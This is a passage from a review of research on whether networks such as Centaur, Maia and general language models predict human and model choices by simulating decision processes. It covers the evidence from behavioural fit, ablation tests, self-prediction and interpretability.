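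Suppose a player takes the ship that usually goes to the blue planet, lands on the red one by chance and gets treasure there. If she repeats whatever last brought treasure, she will take the same ship again, but if she plans, she will take the other ship, because it usually goes to the red planet. Suppose also that each ship reaches its usual planet 70% of the time, and that the best alien on the red planet gives treasure 80% of the time and the best one on the blue planet 30%. The ship that usually goes to the red planet will then bring treasure 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65% of the time, and the other ship 45%.

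Some people mostly plan in this game, some mostly repeat earlier choices, and others mix the two. When Centaur played by itself, it produced sessions of all three kinds. Planning earns more, so Centaur reproduced a human weakness as well as a strength.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that such results don't show that Centaur decides as people do, since different processes can give the same output. They tried to match its accuracy on the two-step task with five general-purpose language models that they had not fine-tuned on human choices. Centaur's loss was 0.51. The best of the five models, Llama 4 Maverick, had a loss of about 0.54, and the others had losses between 0.55 and 0.58.

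This is weak evidence that other models can do what Centaur does. The models could consult a file that listed where each ship would go and which aliens would give rewards on each turn, information the human players didn't have. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current turn's rewards from the file, the loss rose to 0.67 for Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. They also estimated the probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from the network. Da Pelo and colleagues warn that the scores are not strictly comparable.

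Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur with a list of what people seem to need for the two-step task. A player must learn from each reward as it arrives, work out a ship's value from where it is likely to go, and remember the first choice until the result of the second, all with a limited memory. Da Pelo's team credits Centaur only with remembering the first choice, but they base this mostly on the network's design and don't examine its calculations. Centaur's weights don't change during a game, yet its predictions change after each reward because the reward appears in the text. It could also work out a ship's value without a part designed for the purpose, since researchers have found look-ahead inside chess networks that nobody programmed to search. Centaur's lack of a human memory limit is a clearer difference from people.

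### The match to brain activity

Binz and colleagues report that learning to predict choices also made Centaur's internal states more like brain activity. They used brain recordings of 94 people who played the two-step task, and gave Centaur the same sessions as text. For each person and brain region, they fitted a formula that predicted the region's activity from the network's internal states, then tested it on a part of the session they had held back. Centaur's internal states predicted the recordings better than Llama's did, and far better than the quantities in a conventional theory of the task. In the same comparison with recordings of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny and not significant in any single layer of the network.

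A brain and a network can carry the same information without using it in the same way. For example, both have to register whether the player has just found treasure, and the formula can detect this however each one uses it. The two-step result suggests that fine-tuning gave Centaur's states more of the information that people's brains carry during the game, but it doesn't show the steps that lead from this information to a choice.

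Da Pelo and colleagues argue that brain activity is easy to match. They asked general-purpose models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at every choice, and compared these with the recordings. The average correlation was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Centaur's highest was about 0.37. However, their instructions included an example of a typical pattern across the regions. A model that copied this example every time might score well, because some regions are more active than others throughout the game. Binz and colleagues had used a harder test, predicting how the activity of a single region changes over time. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust high correlations across regions, but it does not undermine Centaur's result.

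### How small a model can match the fit

Centaur's accuracy does not depend on its size. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen language models with between 135 million and 14 billion weights on Psych-101. A model with 0.6 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as Centaur, predicted new participants as well as their reproduction of Centaur did. For this model, they had to add and train more weights, relative to its size, than Binz and colleagues had for Centaur. With the same setting as Centaur, they needed a model with about 3 billion weights.

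Fine-tuning mattered much more than model size. It cut the loss of the smallest Qwen model from 0.731 to 0.528, while a version with 14 billion weights had a loss only 0.019 lower. Adding participants from the same experiments also helped less and less.

One reason may be that the models are approaching the limit of what anyone could predict. If a person has no preference between two options and picks one at random, the best a model can do is give each a probability of one half. Psychologists call the best achievable score the noise ceiling. Oh and Gobet think small models are useful for estimating it, but acknowledge that the data may contain patterns this kind of training can't extract.

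The models' performance varied far more on new experiments. Eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare fairly had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on the familiar experiments, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on eighteen new ones. The larger models did better. On the familiar experiments, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did on the new ones.

These results are a strong reason not to infer a decision process from behavioural fit. If all eight models had learned the steps that people follow, their predictions should have continued to agree when the experiments changed. They didn't, so most of the models must have learned something else that worked about equally well on familiar experiments. The larger models may have learned more of the human process, or they may encode more information about the situations in the new experiments.

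A network can also predict human choices without learning from them. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate thousands of realistic problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat, and trained networks to solve them correctly. The networks then predicted human choices in 15 experiments better than several established theories did. They also shared some human biases, such as learning rising straight lines more easily than falling ones, probably because most of the straight lines in the generated problems rose.

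This resembles goal-based inference, since the forecast comes from asking what a good learner would do. It works here because people's biases are sensible in the world they are used to. The networks may still have learned some human assumptions indirectly, because the model that invented the problems had learned from human writing. To fit the human data, the researchers also adjusted how random the networks' choices were.

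### From an accurate network to a readable theory

Psychologists can use an accurate network without assuming that it works like a person. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and his colleagues trained a network on people's choices in about 13,000 gambling problems. Oh and Gobet report that it captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. To find a theory that people could read, Peterson and his colleagues then restricted the network to the kind of formula that decision theorists use, with one curve for how people value money and another for how they treat probabilities, and measured how much each restriction reduced its accuracy.

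The search rediscovered the S-shaped value curve of prospect theory, an influential account of risky choice. It also showed that how people value a gamble depends on the other options in a way that no theory had described. In the resulting theory, people can therefore use different curves for different kinds of problem.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur in a similar way to study how people choose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product good or bad. The researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, to explain people's choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert in a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the theories in the original study but much worse than Centaur.

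The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better). The new rule could still be wrong about how people choose, but psychologists can read it and work out what it implies, for example that one good rating from a very reliable expert can outweigh two from unreliable ones.

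Oh and Gobet describe similar work on a version of four-in-a-row. Researchers trained a network on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players and used it to find mistakes in a theory of how people search ahead. These mistakes had not been apparent from the raw data.

### Predicting chess moves, including the bad ones

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's nine original Maia chess networks each learned from players in one band of skill. The bands ranged from ratings of about 1100 to about 1900. Each network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players near its own band. A predictor's similarity in skill to its target therefore affects its accuracy, even among networks with the same design.

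Later versions of Maia use a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. The latest, Maia-3, matches 57% of human moves, while Stockfish matches at most 41%, although the two figures come from different sets of games. Even a better network couldn't match all of the remaining 43%, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

Mistakes are difficult to predict because there are so many possible ones. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves and 20 of them lose a piece. A beginner is more likely than a stronger player to choose one of the 20, but knowing that he is a beginner doesn't help to predict which one. To predict that, the network has to learn which bad moves look good to beginners.

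Maia may not have learned why those moves look good. Researchers could test this by changing the position. If beginners overlook an attack because the bishop is far away, they should notice it more often when the bishop attacks along the same line from closer by. A network that has learned the reason should predict this even if such positions are rare in its training games.

### Changing the instructions

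If Centaur had learned how people decide, its predictions should change when the instructions change. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised theories on all four, both when they removed the instructions but kept the record of problems, choices and results, and when they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. When they kept only the choices, it still beat the theories on two tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand the instructions.

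The order to answer J is a weaker test than it seems. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the text shows the participant repeatedly disobeying the order, so a person who read it would also expect the disobedience to continue. The first choice would be the most informative, because nothing in the record contradicts the order yet, but Liu and Ding give only overall scores. When they just removed the instructions, the record still described each problem and how many points the participant got, so a reader could work out much of the task.

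Centaur's success when given only the choices is harder to dismiss. People's choices are often predictable from their earlier ones. If somebody presses the same key as last time on 80% of turns, a predictor that uses only this fact can reach a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that Centaur could beat specialised theories without any description of the task. In other tasks, it did worse than the theories once they removed the earlier choices. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's successive choices.

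According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's developers did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's results before the article appeared. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, noted that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with the original text. But he thought they had shifted the burden of proof. The article adds that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success in new situations.

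Oh and Gobet made a more detailed test with eight of their own models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model kept when they removed part of the text. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% on average. For example, a model with a loss of 0.44 on choices between two options, where guessing gives 0.69, would keep 84% of its advantage if its loss rose to 0.48. Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of the problems and results with vague phrases, such as "a shape" or "some points". The models then did worse than guessing, as they did when only the earlier choices remained.

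These models therefore don't rely on earlier choices alone. But a model with no useful information could match guessing by giving every option the same probability. These models did worse than guessing, which suggests that the unfamiliar text misled them, so the test probably exaggerates how much they needed the details. A fairer test would train a new model on only the choices and measure how well it predicts them.

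Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier turns. In one experiment, people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, and each set of objects was unrelated to the last. Shuffling hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions here, as it should. The models had evidently learned when order matters, which is more than simply continuing a sequence.

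### Rewording problems and changing how they work

A small change in wording can greatly change how ethical people consider an action. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour and changed a few words in each. In one, a person who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" instead does it "to shave him". The researchers asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.9 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated it −3.9 before the change and −3.8 after it.

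Centaur did better than this, but its ratings still moved by only 1.25 points on average, while people's moved by 2.20. The correlation between its ratings and people's fell from 0.99 for the original descriptions to 0.61 for the reworded ones. Fine-tuning on human choices seems to have made no difference, since the correlation for Llama fell similarly, from 0.99 to 0.64.

The fall in correlation also shows that the original test was easy. People had judged almost all the original actions clearly good or clearly bad, so a model could get a very high correlation just by sorting them into two groups. Many of the reworded actions were in between. The models in the study are much weaker than those available now, so better models may not make the same mistakes. Still, Centaur's near-perfect agreement with people on the original descriptions was a poor guide to its agreement on the new ones.

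Researchers can also change a game's rules. The magic carpets in Binz and colleagues' test followed the same rules as the spaceships, so patterns learned from one game would work in the other. Suppose instead that players are told each ship now flies to its own planet only 30% of the time. The player again takes the blue planet's ship, lands on the red planet and finds treasure. If she plans, she should now take the same ship again, because it usually goes to the red planet. If she repeats whichever choice last won treasure, she will take that ship under either rule. A network that had learned how planners decide should predict that the new rule will change planners' choices but not repeaters'. A network that had learned only how people usually respond to a rare flight would mispredict the planners' choices.

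### Errors and response times

People make characteristic errors because their memory and attention are limited. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that Centaur has no such limits. In one Psych-101 experiment, people had to remember lists of digits, and Centaur predicted their performance better than the theory Binz and colleagues compared it with. But when Bowers and his colleagues gave Centaur longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits without a mistake (Bowers, 2025), while most people can manage about seven.

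Centaur's input contains the whole list as text, so it can copy the digits instead of remembering them. To predict a person's answers, it has to learn the length at which people start to fail, and its training data covered only the lengths that psychologists had used. A model with a human-like memory would fail on longer lists without needing examples of them. Testing far outside the usual range is therefore a good way to reveal a process error that ordinary tests miss.

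Response times might provide evidence about process, since people usually take longer when a decision requires more work. Binz and colleagues used Hick's law, which says that people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose. They measured Centaur's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to the options. With two options, this uncertainty is highest when both are equally likely and about half as high when one has a 90% chance. A statistical model using Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million human response times, compared with 75% using Llama's and 77% using the specialised theories'. These figures include variation due to differences between groups in the data, such as slower and faster participants, which the statistical model allowed for separately.

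Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this measure adds no information beyond Centaur's accuracy on choices. The uncertainty comes entirely from the choice probabilities, so any model that gave the same probabilities, however it calculated them, would predict the same response times. Centaur itself does not take longer over a difficult choice. Bowers adds that when he asked Centaur to respond within a millisecond, it could do so accurately, which no person can.

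Da Pelo and colleagues seem right about this, but response times could still provide a useful test. Psychologists could look for pairs of problems that people answer in the same proportions but at different speeds. Perhaps 70% choose the first option in both, but one problem takes a second longer because it involves more arithmetic. An accurate model of the choices would give the same probabilities for both problems, so those probabilities couldn't predict the delay. Researchers could then check whether the network takes more layers to settle on an answer to the slower problem. If it did so across many such pairs, that would be evidence that the network's process resembles the human one, which accuracy on the choices could not provide.

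## Language models predicting people and other models

Centaur learned to predict people from records of psychology experiments. Most language models have had no such training, but people still ask them what a customer will buy or how a colleague will react to a refusal. Unlike Maia, a general language model will also make the choice itself when asked. It could therefore forecast a person's choice by making the choice itself and predicting that the person would do the same. This would be simulation, and it would work only to the extent that the model chose as people do. The model could instead work out what would best serve the person's goals, or rely on descriptions of human behavior in its training text.

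### Forecasts that are too rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports tests run in 2024. The researchers asked five models which of two gambles a person would pick, then compared the forecasts with people's actual choices in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, its forecasts correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with the forecasts.

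Suppose someone can choose between $5 for certain and a 60% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a forecaster of this kind expects everyone to gamble, although many people would rather take the $5.

Goal-based inference would produce the same error, since a predictor who assumes that people pursue money efficiently will always forecast the choice with the higher expected value. The models also seemed to make this assumption when they inferred goals from behaviour. Liu and colleagues asked them to rank 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with a form of inverse planning and at 0.97 with people's ranking. People also draw these inferences as if others chose rationally, so a model can seem to understand people well and still mispredict what they do.

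The models' forecasts were much less rational when they answered without writing out their reasoning first. GPT-4-Turbo's immediate forecasts had a correlation of 0.41 with the expected-value rule, lower than the correlation for people's own choices. Written reasoning raised this to 0.93, but raised the correlation with people's choices only from 0.60 to 0.64. GPT-4o also gave less rational forecasts when asked what monkeys would choose, and these were closer to people's actual choices than its forecasts for humans were. It could evidently forecast irrational choices, but didn't do so for humans. It seems to have used stored knowledge about kinds of creature, although a simulator could also give different forecasts for monkeys by changing its inputs.

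These models are now more than two years old. A newer test, *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), compares models with participants in a field experiment on job choices, including offers to work from home. Some participants chose inattentively, but the models did not reproduce this. The paper attributes the difference to developers training models for jobs such as sorting customers' requests, where inattention would be a serious fault. A model that is never inattentive is likely to overestimate how reliably people take the better offer.

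Newer models can nevertheless predict people well when given a record of their past behavior. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested a Claude 5.5 model on a game in which people decide when to explore a less familiar option. Given a player's earlier choices, the model predicted the next ones with a loss of 0.390, compared with 0.400 for a learning theory fitted to other players and 0.693 for guessing.

### Separating simulation from goal-based inference

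A model that simulated people could also predict choices that are too rational, if its own choices were. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the choices itself, as a participant would, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the expected-value rule. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that the leading reasoning models' own choices between risky options are close to those of a rational agent. Such a model would predict rational choices whether it consulted its own preferences or calculated which option paid more on average.

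Simulating people and reasoning from their goals produce different forecasts when the model itself chooses badly. For example, a model might tend to pick whichever gamble is listed first, even if it is worse. Its forecasts of other people's choices should also lean towards the first gamble if it simulates them, but not if it reasons from their goals.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, looked for a link between a model's choices and its forecasts. The models nearly always made the same choice in a given story, so the researchers assigned each model a choice, presented it as the model's own, and asked how many people would agree. In one story, students vote on whether to write their term papers alone or in groups. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would prefer to work alone when told it had chosen that option, and 40% when told it had chosen group work.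 GPT-4's estimates hardly differed in this story (60.0% and 59.7%), but they did differ in the other three. This is weak evidence for simulation, because the choices came from the researchers, not the models' own decision processes. A predictor using a theory could also treat the assigned choice as a hint about what people prefer.

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's own priorities affect its judgment of another model's priorities. Pairs of AI agents negotiated over five issues, each agent with a private table of how many points every issue was worth to it. Another model, which had not taken part but had its own points table, then read the transcript and judged which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators. When its table matched the negotiator's, it was right 66.6% of the time. When the researchers inverted its priorities and left the transcript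 unchanged, it was right 51.6% of the time, still above the 20% expected from guessing.

The reader model did better when its preferences resembled the target's, as would a simulator that failed to set its own preferences aside. But its preference table was part of its instructions, and in the matching condition that table contained the right answer. The model could have been biased toward the largest number in the table without running any decision process. It made some errors in that condition, though, so it can't have relied on the table alone.

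Even a close match between a model's own choices and its forecasts of others' choices would not show which caused the other. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models' own choices are extremely sensitive to the human behaviour recorded in their training data. A model might take the sure $5 because it has learned that people do. Its forecast would then come from stored knowledge, and its choice would follow the forecast. Researchers could test whether a model's choices shape its forecasts by training it to take more risks, without giving it new information about people, and checking whether it starts to forecast more risk-taking by others.

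### Choosing as people do, but weighing things differently

To predict people by consulting its own choices, a model would need those choices to change with circumstances as people's do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) examined whether they do, using about 140,000 shopping questions and 12 models. They asked the models to make choices but did not ask them to predict anyone else's.

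The starting point was a theory of human choice by the economist Pedro Bordalo and his colleagues. According to the theory, a shopper first settles what kind of purchase she is making. In a farm shop she may see jam as a luxury, and in a convenience store as a staple. How she sees it affects how much weight she gives to price and quality, and those weights determine what she buys. The shop therefore affects both her choice and how she will respond if the price goes up.

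Each question offered a standard and a premium version of one of 100 products. In most questions, a sentence before the choice suggested either a treat or a practical purchase, for example by mentioning that the shopper had recently earned a small reward or that this was an ordinary purchase. Sun and colleagues used five types of these cues, each in both versions. They then raised the premium product's price in steps, up to double, and separately made small changes to its quality.

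Every model chose the premium product more often after a treat cue than after a practical one, as people do. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. The researchers could measure the weights on price and quality for only ten of the models, because GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not supply the necessary probabilities. With five types of cue, that left 50 combinations of model and cue. In 26% of them, the treat cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts for people. In 12%, both changes were in the opposite direction, and in the remaining 62%, only one matched the prediction. If the direction of each change had been random, about 25% would have matched on both.

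An invented example shows why this matters for process. Suppose a shopper gives a fancy jar of jam 10 points for being better than the standard one and subtracts 4 points for every extra pound it costs. She buys it if the total is above zero. When one shopper thinks of jam as a treat, she halves the weight she gives to price. Another keeps the same weights but gives the fancy jar 6 extra points.

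| Extra cost of the fancy jar | Practical purchase | Treat, with price counting half as much | Treat, with 6 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3.00 | Standard jar (−2) | Fancy jar (+4) | Fancy jar (+4) |
| £4.50 | Standard jar (−8) | Fancy jar (+1) | Standard jar (−2) |

At £3.00 the two shoppers respond to the idea of a treat in exactly the same way, and the difference in how they weigh things shows only at the higher price.

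The cues affected a model's choice most when it was otherwise unsure, and less when the product clearly belonged to one category, such as dish soap. This fits the theory's first step, in which the shopper decides what kind of purchase it is. The models therefore seem to resemble people in how they categorise a purchase but not in what they do next. Written reasoning led all four models tested with it to show the human pattern, but only for the cue that practically told them to think about enjoying the product.

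No people answered these questions, so the human pattern comes from the theory and from earlier experiments. If people don't reweight price and quality in this setting, the mismatch is weaker evidence. Still, a mismatch like this is better evidence about process than a match would be.

If a model predicted shoppers' choices by consulting its own, it would correctly expect more of them to buy the fancy jam as a treat, but it would often be wrong about how many would stop buying it when the price rose. More facts about the shoppers would not fix this, because it is a process error. A model that relied on consumer research could get the answer right even if its own choices followed a different pattern. Researchers could therefore test for simulation by asking the same models to forecast how shoppers will respond to a price rise and checking whether the errors match each model's own sensitivity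 to price.

### What later training does to forecasts

A model can do a task well and still be bad at predicting how people do it. In one of Hou's tests, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes from time to time. Nox, a small model built for quick decisions, sorted the most cards correctly (32.1%) of the seven open models but predicted people's choices worse than guessing. Minitaur, a small model trained on human choices, predicted them best. However, when Hou made every model take its most probable option, Minitaur also sorted the most cards correctly, so the contrast depends partly on how Hou turned the models' probabilities into choices.

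Training assistants to give good answers may make them worse at predicting people who give bad ones. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions given further training. They used Psych-201, an enlarged version of Centaur's training data, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison.

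The differences were small on average. Binz and colleagues measured them by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and here it averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But among instruction-following Qwen models, d rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the training that came after the base model accounts for the increase.

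One possible cause is overconfidence. If 60% of people choose an option, a model that gives it a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 95% has a loss of 1.23, even though both correctly identify the more popular option. Binz and colleagues found that overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because the later-trained models were also worse at identifying which option people chose. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers replaces the human shortcuts that a base model has learned. Giving the models a person's age, nationality or education made almost no difference to their predictions.

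Later training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur is also a product of later training, but it predicted people on new tasks better than its base model did, by 0.28 on the same scale.

The effect also depends on the situation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and later-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over a sum of money. Each model's score was the correlation between its predictions and what people did.

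| What the models predicted | Base model better | Later-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 pairs | 22 pairs |
| Games with one round | 14 pairs | 57 pairs |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 pairs | 62 pairs |

The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, the later-trained model did better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model did better, by 82 to 4. By then the players had already dealt with each other, and someone who has received an insulting offer may turn down the next one out of resentment, even if accepting would leave them better off.

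Shapira and colleagues conclude that later training shifts predictions from what people do towards what they ought to do, which helps when people behave roughly as they ought to. In the one-round games, they compared the predictions with the equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for later-trained models' predictions, 0.28 for base models' predictions and 0.62 for people's own choices, so by this measure neither kind of model overestimated how rational people are. These models gave their probabilities without written reasoning, and Liu and colleagues' models also didn't overestimate people's rationality when they answered that way. The overestimates may therefore come largely from the reasoning a model does before it makes a forecast.

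An assistant might also predict badly because it gives its own choice instead of forecasting someone else's. Shapira and colleagues tested this in the bargaining and negotiation games by telling the models to predict what a human would do. The base model still predicted better in 105 of 108 comparisons. The assistants may have simulated people using their own way of choosing, which training had altered, or training may have changed how they use what they know about people. They can't simply have lost that knowledge, since they predicted better than base models in the one-round games and lotteries.

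### Models that predict themselves

Likeness is easier to control when the target is also a language model, because researchers can ask a model to predict itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model had to predict the second letter of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u".

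The researchers trained each model on 30,000 such facts about its own answers. They then trained a different model on the same kind and number of facts about the first one, and tested how well both predicted the first model's answers to sets of questions that neither had seen. If the predictions depended only on the training examples, the two should have done about equally well.

| Target | Accuracy when the target predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
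|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so the advantage can't be due to one being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions still matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A stored description of its old habits would have gone out of date, whereas a simulation changes whenever the decision process does.

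The researchers suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then picks out the letter. This would be simulation in the strict sense, and under ideal conditions, because the question contains the exact input and the process is the target's own. The models were still wrong about half the time, so having the right process doesn't guarantee that a predictor can use it.

The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of a response, any better than by always giving the most common answer. Self-simulation would explain this, since a network can't work through a whole story before it produces its first word. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a hint or to a question such as "Are you sure?". In this test, Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time,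 and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model's advantage over a very different model might come from similarity alone. They tested 21 open models without any special training. In one experiment, they asked each model which of two sentences was better English and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and every other model gave to the sentences. The answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. But a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a model that differed only in its random starting weights.

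Song and colleagues conclude that the models have no privileged access to themselves. This is consistent with the similarity requirement, since a model that simulates should predict a nearly identical model about as well as itself, and both better than a dissimilar one. But the results are only weak evidence that the models did simulate, because the correlations in the grammar experiment never exceeded 0.25, and similar models would also agree if they had merely learned the same things about English. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position, that models do predict themselves better because predictor and target share the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't require them to be aware of their own processing.

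Later results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict it better than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. Similarity may again explain this, because the comparison did not include a nearly identical model. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict their own and each other's responses to changes in a prompt. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

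*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models could predict how often they would behave in certain ways across a set of questions. When they read a record of their past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted their behaviour from the same records with a correlation of 0.28. Seeing the exact questions raised the models' own score to 0.24.

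These results may differ from Binder and colleagues' because the tasks differ. To find the second letter of a one-word answer, a model needs to run its own process once on a given input. To predict how often it will do something over many questions, it would have to run the process many times and keep count, and a record of past behaviour is as useful to an outsider as to the model itself. A more direct test of the similarity requirement would combine the two designs by giving two nearly identical models Binder and colleagues' training and having each predict the other. If similarity is what matters, each model should predict the other almost as well as it predicts itself, and its predictions of the other should get worse as further training makes the two less alike.

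## What has been found inside networks that predict agents

Two networks can give the same forecasts but compute them differently, so researchers also examine a network's internal activity, the numbers it calculates on its way to an output. The two main methods are probing and intervention. In probing, researchers record the activity on many inputs and fit a simple formula that estimates some property from it, such as whether a chess piece is under attack. They then test the formula on inputs they held back. In an intervention, they change the activity while the network is running and see what happens to the output.

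Suppose a network predicts whether a woman will take an umbrella. Its internal activity encodes both the weather forecast and the colour of the sky, which it receives as inputs, but its prediction depends only on the forecast. A probe could read the colour from that activity, but an intervention would show that the colour doesn't affect the prediction. If researchers replaced the activity for a grey sky with the activity for a blue one, the prediction would stay the same, but it would change if they replaced the activity for the forecast.

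A probe can also find a quantity that the network never calculates. With the two-state source, a flexible enough probe could work out the chance that the source is in B from a network that only counts 1s. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that if a probe can read several different descriptions of a situation from a network, the probe's success doesn't show which one the network uses.

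Researchers intervene by copying activity from a run on one input into a run on another (patching), removing a component's contribution (ablation), or adding a fixed pattern to the activity (steering). A large enough change will disrupt any network, so they compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size or a change elsewhere in the network.

### Beliefs about a hidden source

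Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used probing to test whether transformers track a source's hidden state. They trained a transformer on mess3, a source with three hidden states and three symbols. For each sequence, they calculated the probability of each state given the symbols so far, then fitted a linear formula to read these probabilities from the network's last layer. When plotted, the correct probabilities form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and the formula's readings closely reproduced it.

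Two checks showed that the fitting did not create the fractal. A formula fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, and shuffling which probabilities belonged to which sequence made the pattern collapse to a point.

A network trained to predict the next symbol would need to track more than the odds of that symbol, as Shai and colleagues show with a source that repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random choice of 0 or 1. An observer who has just seen 0 and then 1 knows that the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely for an observer who has seen only 1 and then 0, because the next digit may be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. But the first observer knows that the digit after next will be a 0, while the second should give that a probability of 25%.

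The researchers therefore trained a transformer on a source with many such cases. The source prints two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. When the researchers combined the activity from all the layers, the distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between the correct beliefs about the source (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than the distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network evidently keeps information that helps only with later predictions.

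This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce belief-tracking even when the source does none. However, a probe can't show how much the forecasts depend on that tracking.

### Look-ahead in chess networks

The clearest evidence of planning inside a network comes from Leela, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network without the search program that normally accompanies it. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a smaller version of Leela did not, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them.

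In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board in each puzzle that changed Leela's choice but had little effect on the smaller network's. They then copied Leela's activity for one square of the altered board into a run on the original board.

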